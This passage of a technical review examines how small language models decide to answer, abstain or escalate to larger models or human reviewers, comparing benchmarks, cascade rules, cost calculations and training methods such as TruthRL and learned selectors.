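- **Supportive:** all five come from the passages marked as supporting the answer, with repeats where necessary.
- **Degraded:** three support the answer, and two look relevant but don't contain it.
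- **Missing:** all five look relevant but don't contain the answer.
- **Misleading:** one supporting passage has its answer replaced with a wrong one, and the other four don't contain the answer.

For example, one question asks who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The original passage names Tami Lynn, and the misleading version names Anne Archer. Models should answer in the first two conditions and abstain in the last two.

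Setiawan tested Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with five policies. The first is an instruction to answer using only the context. The second adds an instruction to abstain if the context lacks enough information, and the third adds a further instruction to reason first about whether it has enough. The last two use the second prompt and then compare the result with the model's answer from memory.

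The benchmark has two error measures. "Hallucination when should abstain" is the share of questions that the model answers when the evidence is missing or misleading, and it counts even correct answers as errors. "False abstention cost" is the share of questions on which a policy abstains although the passages support an answer. It is measured only on questions that the model gets right with supportive passages and the basic abstention prompt.

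| Policy | Misleading: answered | Supportive: right answers withheld | Degraded: right answers withheld | Supportive: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 58.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 91.7% |
| Told to abstain | 41.6% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 79.3% |
| Told to reason first | 37.8% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 78.5% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 49.8% | 55.7% | 33.4% |
| Passage check | 14.0% | 31.0% | 51.4% | 54.7% |

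With the basic abstention prompt, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when it was misleading. In the misleading condition, 63% of their answers repeated the planted error and only 3% were right.

The zero in the second row is true by definition, because that policy determines which questions the false abstention cost covers. Out of 3,000 attempts with supportive passages, the abstention prompt still turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 173 of those answers had been right.

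The 41.6% averages very different results. The models answered 63% of the misleading Natural Questions but only 20% of the HotpotQA ones. Setiawan's explanation is that replacing a name in a HotpotQA passage often breaks a chain of connected facts, which makes the text look inconsistent. When a question is about a single fact, the name can be replaced without changing anything else in the passage.

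Not all of these answers should count as failures to follow instructions. The prompt told the models to use only the context and to abstain if it lacked enough information. A passage naming Anne Archer contains enough information to answer the question, but that information is false. The models could rarely have known this, since they got only 12% of these questions right from memory. A person who had never heard of the song would probably give the same answer. Setiawan notes that the test requires models to check whether the evidence is correct, though the prompt only tells them to check whether it is sufficient.

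### Sufficient context

Joren and colleagues similarly define a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is right. The misleading passage about Anne Archer would therefore qualify. Under this definition, a judge can assess sufficiency without knowing the answer, but even a perfect judge would let false passages through.

Their results for insufficient evidence look much worse than Setiawan's. On a set of difficult, hand-labelled cases, five models, the smallest of which was Gemma 2 27B, answered 27% to 50% of the questions with insufficient context. Mistral 7B abstained on only 11.8% of the MuSiQue questions, although more than half had insufficient context. Even if all its abstentions were on those questions, it answered at least 79% of them. Setiawan's models, about the same size as Mistral 7B, answered 1% or less of such questions.

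The reply format may explain much of this difference. Joren and colleagues' main prompt asked for an accurate answer, required the reply to end with "The answer is:", and didn't mention abstaining. GRAB-RAG required the model to choose "answer" or "abstain" in every reply. Even when they weren't told when to abstain, the models Setiawan tested answered less than 4% of the questions with missing evidence, except that Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of those from Natural Questions. A developer could probably prevent many unsupported answers by requiring the model to make this choice explicitly.

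The evidence also differed. Setiawan removed every passage that contained the answer and excluded HotpotQA's yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues' insufficient contexts could contain part of the answer or narrow the options, and a model could guess the rest or fill it in from memory. The larger models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Therefore, some answers that GRAB-RAG would treat as errors were useful.

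For this reason, Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining whenever the context is insufficient. They fed a sufficiency label and the model's confidence into a simple classifier, and used the classifier's score to decide when to answer. For Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, this raised accuracy on the answered questions by more than 10 points at the most cautious settings. The label did not improve results on MuSiQue, where the same model got only 18.4% right.

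Small models would need a less compute-intensive way to judge sufficiency. In this method, a 24-billion-parameter model produced the label, and the most accurate judge tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with human labels 93% of the time. A device that can run a 24-billion-parameter model to check the evidence could use that model to answer the question instead. Fine-tuning a small model to recognise missing information might avoid the need for the larger one.

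### When documents contradict the model's memory

To check whether a passage is true, a system needs something to compare it with. GRAB-RAG's conflict check uses the model's memory. The model answers once with the passages and once without them, and the system abstains if the two answers differ. If the model declines to answer from memory or states a confidence below 50%, the system keeps the answer based on the passages.

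The check reduced the share of misleading questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it is not good at telling false passages from true ones. Compared with the abstention prompt alone, it blocked about 68% of the answers based on misleading passages and 58% of those based on supportive ones. It also withheld half of the answers the models would have got right.

A weak memory makes this almost inevitable. Suppose 90% of passages are right and the model's memory is right 33% of the time, about the best rate in Setiawan's test. If the two never give the same wrong answer, the passage is still right in 86% of the cases where they disagree. With a memory that is right 12% of the time, it is right in 89% of them. Disagreement is therefore only weak evidence against the passage, and abstaining every time mostly discards correct answers. The check becomes more useful as the model's memory improves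 or as false passages become more common.

The confidence cut-off did little to exclude wrong answers from memory. When the models answered without passages, their stated confidence averaged 91%, much like the saturated percentages in the studies by Shen and Cacioli. Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95% of the HotpotQA questions from memory, so the check reduced the share of misleading questions it answered there only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

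The passage check uses a separate language model to judge whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory, instead of comparing two answers. It blocked nearly as many misleading answers as the comparison did and withheld fewer right ones, 31.0% instead of 49.8%. But it fails when the answer from memory matches the false passage. Under this policy, Llama answered 15 of the misleading Natural Questions, all incorrectly.

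To find out how often right answers were withheld because of Llama's poor memory, Setiawan replaced its remembered answer with the correct one and removed the confidence cut-off. On Natural Questions with supportive passages, the share of right answers withheld fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the share of misleading questions answered stayed at about 7%. The passage check can therefore work well with supportive passages if it has a reliable answer to compare them with. With degraded passages, it still withheld 58.3% of the right answers, possibly because it treated irrelevant passages as contradictions. Setiawan suggests that a second, independent search or agreement between passages could provide the comparison in practice, but tested neither.

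## Escalating to a larger model or a person

When a small model can't answer a question well from memory or from retrieved documents, a larger model or a person may still be able to. The usual way to escalate is a cascade. The small model answers first, and software reads a confidence signal, such as the probability of the answer's tokens. If the signal is above a threshold, the user gets the small model's answer. Otherwise, the software passes the question to the larger model or person and returns the new answer.

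A low signal suggests that the small model is wrong, but escalating helps only if the recipient is more likely to be right. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and escalating has a penalty of 0.10. On one question, the small model has a 30% chance of being right and the larger model has a 35% chance. Escalating gains 0.05 and costs 0.10, so the question should stay. On another question, the chances are 60% and 95%, so escalating gains 0.35 and is well worth the price. No confidence threshold gets both questions right, because any threshold high enough to pass on the one at 60% also passes on the one at 30%. (If the system can abstain for 0.30, it should do that on the 30% question.)

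### When low confidence is enough

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for a cascade of two models. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that the small and the large model answer a particular question correctly, and let *c* be the cost of escalating. Keeping the question has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*₁, and passing it on has one of 1 − *p*₂ + *c*. The system should therefore escalate when

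*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*.

A confidence threshold uses only *p*₁. It still matches the best rule if ranking the questions by *p*₁ gives the same order as ranking them by *p*₁ − *p*₂. The simplest case is a large model that is equally reliable on every question. The best rule is then to escalate when *p*₁ is below *p*₂ − *c*, which is the threshold from *Knowing When to Ask for Help* in the section on scoring. A threshold also works if the large model is less accurate on the questions where the small one is less accurate, as long as its accuracy falls by less. It failed in the example above because *p*₂ fell by 60 points between the two questions while *p*₁ fell by 30.

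Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations where confidence is a poor basis for deciding when to escalate. The large model may be a specialist, good at only some of the questions. The reference answers may be partly random, so neither model can do better than chance. Or the questions may differ from those the models were trained on, and the change may affect the two models unequally. For a language model, an unanswerable question, such as the one about the dog's dose, has much the same effect as a random reference answer.

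One experiment tested the specialist case by pairing a general image classifier with a larger one trained on all the dog pictures but only a few of the others. Confidence-based escalation wasted calls to the larger model on pictures without dogs. A small network trained to predict when the first model would be wrong and the second right did better. It learned from pictures that both models had classified, but at run time it needed only the first model's output. It gave little or no benefit when both models were generalists, and in one setting it fitted its training pictures closely but did poorly on new ones. All these experiments used image classifiers.

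Assuming a constant *p*₂ can also make a cascade look better than it is. In one simulation, the senior model had a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, however hard, and the cascade reached 96% accuracy. *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, which reports the simulation, warns against giving this advantage any weight, because it would shrink or vanish if the senior model tended to get the same questions wrong as the junior.

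### Small-model cascades against random escalation

Random escalation is the natural baseline for a cascade. Sending half the questions to a better model raises accuracy even if they are chosen at random, so a confidence signal should be judged only by the accuracy it adds beyond that.

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with three pairs of models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The small model in each pair had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the larger one had 3 to 4 billion. The models answered multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and the confidence signal was the gap in probability between the small model's top two options. This table shows the average across the three pairs when each cascade escalates half the questions. Picking the "best half" requires knowing which model was right, so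 no real system could do it.

| Accuracy | Small only | Random half | Least confident half | Best half | Large only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 41.5% | 55.7% | 58.6% | 76.7% | 69.9% |
| Topic classification | 62.1% | 73.2% | 77.1% | 88.2% | 84.6% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 17.1% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 34.2% | 26.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from using the larger model at all. On reading comprehension, escalating at random adds 14 points, and choosing by confidence adds another 3. Those 3 points are about 14% of the gap between a random choice and the best one. The figure is 26% for topic classification and zero for knowledge and reasoning.

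On the knowledge questions, the small models got 63% to 86% wrong even among the fifth where they were most confident, and the larger models corrected only 16% to 22% of those errors. The larger models were only 9 points more accurate on the knowledge questions overall, so with an escalation penalty of 0.10, escalating at random would lose more than it gained. Escalating by these confidence thresholds would too.

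A cascade can also save less computation than it seems to, because both models process every escalated question. If running time is proportional to size, a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes 43% as long as a 4-billion one, so the cascade is faster than the larger model alone only if it escalates fewer than 57% of the questions. Hossen and colleagues measured cascades that took 28% to 58% less time than the larger models alone at 25% escalation, and 1% to 32% less at 50%. In the worst case at 50%, the cascade used slightly more energy than the larger model alone. One reason is that the questions the smaller model is least confident about can also be the longest.

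With a single threshold for all four languages, questions in some languages went to the larger model more often than questions in others. When half of all questions were escalated, the highest and lowest escalation rates differed by up to 30 percentage points. English had the lowest rate in five of the nine combinations of task and model pair. Escalating the same share of questions in every language raised average accuracy in English by 1.35 points, lowered it by about half a point or less in the other languages, and hardly changed overall accuracy.

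### Questions too hard to escalate

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, sorted 200 questions by the share of a group of models that got them wrong. They then compared GPT-5.4 with the average of two weaker models, one from the Gemma family and one from the Phi family:

| Difficulty | Questions | Weaker models | GPT-5.4 | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
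| Hardest | 33 | 0% | 33% | +33 points |
| Hard | 35 | 23% | 69% | +46 points |
| Easy | 37 | 61% | 92% | +31 points |
| Easiest | 95 | 100% | 94% | −6 points |

The gain peaks just below the hardest questions, which GPT-5.4 also starts to get wrong. The 0% and 100% figures suggest that the weaker models' results helped define the difficulty bands, which would also exaggerate the loss on the easiest questions.

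Bao and colleagues tried escalating only the questions that a small model answered with moderate confidence. They reworded each question seven times, measured how often the model's answers agreed, and escalated the question when agreement fell between a lower and an upper limit. The small models were Qwen3-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, and escalated questions went to GPT-5.5.

The results give this idea little support. In three of four comparisons, the policy beat the best alternative by less than a percentage point, or at most two questions out of 280. In the fourth, Phi-4 reached 76.4%, against 72.1% for the best alternative. The lower limit probably doesn't help much because, in the paper's table, escalating the hardest questions still gained more than escalating the easy ones. It would help more if the recipient failed on nearly all the hardest questions.

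In three of the four comparisons, the best alternative was random escalation, so ordinary thresholds on agreement, answer length and token entropy did no better than chance. Measuring agreement also takes a lot of computation, because the small model has to answer seven extra versions of each question.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that grade other models' answers. Escalating the cases with the closest scores captured 5% of the possible gain. Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval and escalating the cases with the widest intervals captured 26%, but used about twice as many output tokens.

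### Price, delay and the strength of the larger model

Cascades of commercial models can do much better. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested three cascades on conversations from the education website Khan Academy, in which a chatbot asks high-school students to explain their mathematical reasoning. The models judged whether each conversation met a marking criterion, and the small ones also stated their confidence. Three human raters made the same 2,100 judgements, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The table uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with that verdict on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

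| Small and large model | Escalated | Small alone | Cascade | Large alone | Saving against large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

Burleigh did not test random escalation, but escalating a random 7% of decisions would close roughly 7% of the gap between the two Claude models. The cascade closed about half of it. The Gemini cascade closed about 60% of the gap between its models by escalating 13% of the decisions, so Flash-Lite's confidence values picked out weak judgements well, even though it stated only three different ones. Burleigh treats this as the one failure among the three cascades, because Flash-Lite stated so few values and the result stayed measurably below the large model's. Having only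 three values did prevent the developer from fine-tuning the threshold.

Small models in general would probably do worse than these results. The companies haven't published the sizes of their small models, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.86. Shen and Cacioli measured 0.47 to 0.68 for open models of known size. The choice of model can also matter more than the cascade. Claude Haiku alone agreed with the raters slightly better than GPT-5.4 did, at about a quarter of the price.

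Users notice delay especially on escalated questions. The Claude cascade's median response time was 2.1 seconds, about the same as Haiku's, but its slowest 5% of responses took more than 8.2 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for Haiku alone.

The larger model has to be good at the questions escalated to it. The large models' kappa on the decisions that the cascades escalated was only 0.47 to 0.67, far below their overall scores. The small models' kappa on the same decisions was 0.21 to 0.50, so escalating still helped.

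Mudgal gives a cruder illustration, using repeated sampling as the signal to escalate. SmolLM2-360M gained 3 points on average when it escalated to a 1.7-billion-parameter model from its own family, and 26 points with the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini. Escalating to Phi-3.5-mini probably does help more, but the sizes of the gains are unreliable. Each test had about 20 questions, and the small model's own accuracy on one dataset was 70% in one run and 40% in the other. Mudgal also doesn't report how Phi-3.5-mini did alone. On one dataset, the cascade escalated 80% of the questions, so a user might have done as well by running Phi-3.5-mini on every question, without the five samples for each.

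Other signals are sometimes better triggers for escalation than confidence. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter agent that answers business questions by writing database queries. Automatic checks reject faulty queries, and the ones that pass look so alike that a simple confidence score hardly varies among them. Escalation was worthwhile mainly when the small model had produced nothing usable. In *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026), a model on the programmer's machine suggests code. The system calls a cloud model if the suggestion's first few tokens have a low average probability, or if the programmer ignores the suggestion and keeps typing.

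### Escalating single steps of a task

An agent, a model that works through a task by calling software tools, makes many decisions along the way, and it can escalate each one separately. Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, put a model called Jev in charge of the routine ones. Jev picks an option from a fixed list and attaches a confidence, but it can't write text. When its confidence is below a threshold, or the step needs writing, a strong language model takes over. They compared this system, REFLEX, with ordinary agents on 100 simulated tasks:

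| Policy | Tasks completed | Strong-model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model only | 88% | 4.10 |
| Cheaper model only | 87% | 0 |
| Cheaper model, deciding for itself when to escalate | 87% | 2.04 |
| REFLEX, threshold 0.5 | 95% | 1.12 |
| REFLEX, threshold 0.95 | 88% | 2.30 |

The cheaper language model called the strong model twice per task but completed no more tasks than it did alone. REFLEX completed more tasks than the strong model with 73% fewer calls to it. Raising the threshold made REFLEX worse, presumably because it then escalated more decisions that Jev was getting right to a model that sometimes got them wrong.

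Escalating by Jev's confidence also gave a far lower error rate than escalating at random. Wu and Lim averaged the error rate over the same levels of coverage for both and got 0.019 for Jev and 0.145 for random escalation. Jev took over 99% of the strong model's tool choices, but only 28% of its decisions about whether to ask the user for clarification.

The advantage was smaller on tasks from outside benchmarks. In conversations with simulated customers, REFLEX cost 3.7 times less than the strong model alone, with no clear difference in success, but a cheap cascade of ordinary language models was still competitive. Because Jev doesn't generate text, these results are better evidence of the value of a good signal than of what small language models can do.

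### Models that choose their own threshold

In most of these cascades, software outside the model applies the threshold, but in the test by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, introduced in the section on scoring, the model itself chooses whether to escalate. The test used four main sets of records of human decisions: whether hotel guests cancelled, whether lenders approved loans, whether readers found Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films viewers preferred. A fifth set, on ethical dilemmas about self-driving cars, served as a side check. Each of eight models first predicted the human decision, then saw that prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

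Let *c*ₑ be the cost of an error and *c*ₕ the cost of escalating. For a recipient who is always right, the threshold *p*₂ − *c* from above becomes

1 − *c*ₕ/*c*ₑ.

When an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 75%. The person who receives the escalation is always right here, because the task is to predict what that person decided.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's implicit threshold by adding a hint to the prompt about how accurate its prediction was likely to be, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They varied this accuracy, fitted a line to the escalation rates, and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as the threshold. The right-hand column gives the cost ratio, calculated from the formula, at which that threshold would be best.

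| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | no finite value |

(A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even when the hint makes the model certain to be right.)

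The prompts didn't say how to weigh errors against escalation, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But GPT-5-nano, the smaller OpenAI model, behaves as if it gave errors five times the weight that GPT-5-mini does, whereas the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one. A developer therefore has to measure each model's threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hint and used the change in escalation rates to infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the cases. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for particular groups of questions ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high.

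They then tried telling two of the models that an error cost four times as much as escalating. The table gives the share of choices that matched the 75% threshold:

| | No costs stated | Costs stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 64.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 73.2% | 87.1% |

The left column is hard to interpret because it scores the models on a cost ratio they weren't given. The right column is more useful. The 9-billion-parameter model hardly responded to the stated costs until it could reason before choosing, which added 15 points.

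Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used worked replies to train Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. For example, with 91% accuracy and a ratio of 4, the result is 0.36, so the model should act. The trained model's choices were 100% correct in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3% correct in the other. They were also 100% correct on the film data, which were not used in training.

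But the prompt supplied the model's accuracy. Without that hint, the model made up a figure, typically 75% to 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. Even that score overstates its ability, because the test used cost ratios from 2 to 50, and at both ends any guess from 75% to 85% leads to the correct decision: the threshold is 50% at a ratio of 2, so the model acts, and 98% at a ratio of 50, so it escalates. At a ratio of 4, where the guess matters, the score was only 48% to 68%. The training taught the model a calculation that a developer could write in one line of code, but didn't solve the harder problem of estimating its own accuracy.

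### When a person receives the question

Content moderation suits escalation to people because platforms already employ reviewers. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues at the company Zefr, the Technion and Reichman University, 2026) trains a simple classifier to predict when a language model's moderation decisions are wrong. The model answers "yes", "no", "not enough evidence" or "the policy doesn't cover this". The classifier combines the probabilities of these answers with the model's stated confidence, and decisions with a low predicted chance of being right go to a reviewer.

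The two "inconclusive" answers can lead to different kinds of escalation. An unclear video can go to a senior reviewer, while a gap in the policy means someone needs to rewrite the policy.

On a text dataset with 150 errors among about 900 test decisions, the classifier sent 148 of GPT-4o-mini's decisions to reviewers, while the best single confidence signal sent 331. Bachar and colleagues report an expected cost of $38 for the classifier, $132 for the single signal and $127 for no review.

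The dollar figures are misleading, because the cost formula counts each caught error twice. It leaves out the cost of the error, as it should, and then subtracts that cost again as a saving. They set the price of a review at 0.64 of the cost of an error, so reviewing a batch of decisions pays only if more than 64% of them are wrong. Their published scores imply these approximate results, in units of one error:

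| Policy | Reviewed | Share of reviewed decisions that were wrong | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no review | 0 | none | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-4o-mini, single signal | 331 | 35% | 33 | 245 |
| GPT-4o-mini, classifier | 148 | 71% | 45 | 140 |
| Qwen3-14B, classifier | 205 | 55% | 37 | 168 |

The classifier is much better than the single signal, but it saves about 7% compared with no review, not the 70% that the reported dollar figures suggest. For Qwen3-14B, the smallest model of known size tested on this dataset, reviews would cost more than they saved. Cheaper reviews or costlier errors would change this. For example, the Qwen total falls to 78 at a review price of 0.2. On a second dataset, of short videos, the classifier had no reported saving over the single signals for Qwen3-14B.

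These totals still assume that reviewers make no mistakes. The videos appear to come from *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), which used professional reviewers' labels as the correct answers, so a reviewer can't be wrong by that standard.

Burleigh found that Khan Academy's three raters all agreed on 90% of the decisions and split two to one on the rest. Stated confidence was lower on the split decisions for all three small models, and the raters took longer on decisions where that confidence was low. A cascade that escalates on low confidence therefore tends to send people the questions on which they are slowest and least reliable.

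Reviewer errors and longer review times both lower the threshold for escalating. Suppose an error has a penalty of 1 and a review normally has a penalty of 0.10. With a perfect reviewer, the small model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 0.90. If reviewers get 20% of the hard questions wrong and take twice as long over them, the review penalty doubles to 0.20. The threshold for those questions is then the reviewers' accuracy minus the review penalty, or 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the small model should not escalate a hard question it has a 70% chance of getting right.

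Reviewers also have limited hours. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that capping the share of escalated questions is equivalent to applying a suitable fixed penalty to each escalation. Suppose the recipient in Bao and colleagues' table could take only 35 of the 200 questions. All 35 should come from the "hard" band, where escalation gains 46 points per question. An easy question would gain only 31 points and take the place of a hard one. A small gain would justify escalation if there were no limit or penalty, but under this limit a question should be escalated only if it gains more than 33 points, the most available on any question left out. None of the studies here tested people with limited hours, though Bachar and colleagues suggest treating escalation as a problem of allocating scarce resources.

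## Training a small model to decide better

The policies in the earlier sections mostly work with a model as it comes. A developer can also train for the decision itself, by one of three main routes:

| Route | Data it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | Questions sorted by whether this model can answer them, with a target reply for each | The model's answers and its abstentions |
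| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors | Questions with known answers, and a grader for the many replies the model samples | The model's answers and its abstentions |
| Separate selector | The model's own answers, each marked right or wrong | Which answers the user sees |

A selector does not change the model's answers, so any improvement comes from better decisions. The other two approaches can also change answer quality, which makes their results harder to interpret.

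### Supervised examples

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) established the basic method for the first route in *R-Tuning*. They ran a model once over a set of training questions and compared its answers with the reference answers. They then added "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't, and fine-tuned the model on the result. In a common variant, which Zhou and colleagues used, "I don't know" replaces the answer to any question outside the model's knowledge. A developer has to repeat the labelling for each model, because the labels depend on what that model knows.

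R-Tuning's benefit for small models was slight. Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which rises when right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a 13-billion-parameter model's average precision was 69% after R-Tuning and 52% after ordinary fine-tuning. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the differences across the four comparisons ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.0.

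*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) added a third action, asking the user for missing information, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 9,000 examples of all three. According to the abstract, abstention recall rose from 13.3% to 58.1% and the hallucination rate fell from 42.7% to 33.8%. The paper's results don't show that the training caused either change. The hallucination rates are for two systems without fine-tuning, a plain retrieval pipeline (42.7%) and one with hand-written rules for when to answer (33.8%). The paper gives no hallucination rate for the fine-tuned model. The recall figures come from different tests. The pipeline with rules scored 13.3% on a test of 900 questions, where the plain pipeline scored 26.0%, while the 58.1% comes from a test of 5,218 questions.

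The prompts also contained a clue to the correct action. Each one listed the information missing from the question, and Baidya's preparation step always left that list empty when the correct action was to answer. A deployed model would have to work out for itself what is missing. Even with this help, the fine-tuned model chose correctly only 25.6% of the time in multi-turn conversations, less than the 33% expected from picking one of the three actions at random. Baidya attributes this to a length limit that cut off the earlier turns, but some of the training examples are also odd. In one, the user asks how an album sold, and the target reply is to ask the user for the album's sales performance.

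### Rewards that penalise errors

In reinforcement learning, the model replies to the same question several times, a grader scores the replies, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a model abstains once and gives a wrong answer once. If every reply except a right answer scores −1, the two replies get the same score and the model learns nothing from comparing them. If abstaining scores 0 instead, the abstention is above the average, so training makes it more likely.

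Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5 in the scoring rule. An abstention then beats the group's average whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the average for Qwen2.5-7B without documents:

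| Qwen2.5-7B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scores −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| TruthRL, abstaining scores 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The last two rows differ only in the reward for abstaining. Changing it cut wrong answers by 57.7 points and right answers by 10, so the change is a net improvement whenever *t* is above about 0.15.

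TruthRL also worked on smaller models. These are the results on CRAG with the web pages in the prompt:

| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0% | 48.9% | 45.1% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.1% | 38.1% | 45.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0% | 50.4% | 38.4% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 56.6% | 43.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.2% | 58.2% | 27.1% | 18.2% |

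Four of the five models abstained more and still got more questions right, so the training must also have improved their answers, perhaps by teaching them to read the pages better. Fresh replies seem to matter, because when Wei and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.1 8B on a fixed set of preferred and rejected replies, it still got 43.7% wrong.

Mohamadi and colleagues call their version "reinforced hesitation". They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, with a different penalty for errors in each run. Without a penalty, the model got about 85% right and 14.5% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves about 3% for errors and malformed replies. According to the paper's summary, errors were below 2%. With a penalty of 5, it got 66% right and about 0.6% wrong, as inferred from the published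 scores.

This is the best evidence that a model well under 3 billion parameters can learn to abstain selectively. But a logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, and the model can detect when its reasoning has gone wrong. A question about an obscure award gives the model much less information for judging whether its answer is right.

### A separate selector

Terven and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a selector on the same model, Qwen3-14B, which is somewhat too large to count as small. The model received trivia questions from TriviaQA but no documents. Each method had to respect a stated threshold *t*. Reinforcement learning used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in training, and the main test used 0.65 and 0.85.

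The original model answered each of 2,000 questions four times to produce training data for the selector. The selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, then learned to predict whether each of the 8,000 answers was right, seeing only the question and the answer. This is a trained version of P(True). After calibration on 500 other questions, the system showed an answer only if the answer's predicted chance of being right was above *t*. The baseline, a calibrated filter, did the same with the untrained model's P(True).

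The four reinforcement-learning variants trained the model itself to answer or abstain:

- **A** compared replies in groups of four and practised each question at one threshold.
- **B** compared replies in groups of eight, again at one threshold.
- **C** also used groups of eight, but practised each question at all three thresholds.
- **D** was like C, except that the reward always used *t* = 0.75, whatever threshold the prompt stated.

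Terven and colleagues trained each variant and the selector with three random seeds. The scores in the table are in points per 100 questions, averaged over the seeds and the two test thresholds. NQ-Open is drawn from Natural Questions, and none of the training or calibration used it.

| | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open score | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in prompt, no training | −14.1 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.9 | 74.1% |
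| Variant A | −0.9 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −3.8 | 55.6% |
| Variant B | −0.1 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −3.6 | 54.1% |
| Variant C | 0.9 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.3 | 48.5% |
| Variant D | −2.7 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −7.7 | 58.5% |
| Calibrated filter | 2.4 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.1 | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 4.2 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.2 | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | none | 0 | none |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and got fewer of them wrong. Its score was higher with all three seeds, and the 99% confidence interval for the gain was 1.0 to 2.6 points.

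The averages combine two different effects. At *t* = 0.65, coverage stayed at 40% to 41% while the error rate among answers fell from 23.0% to 16.2%. At *t* = 0.85, the filter answered only 2 of the 2,000 questions, whereas the selector answered 20.9% and got 11.3% of those wrong. The stricter threshold therefore accounted for nearly all the extra coverage but only about a fifth of the gain in score, because the selector's accuracy there, 88.7%, was only slightly above the 85% threshold.

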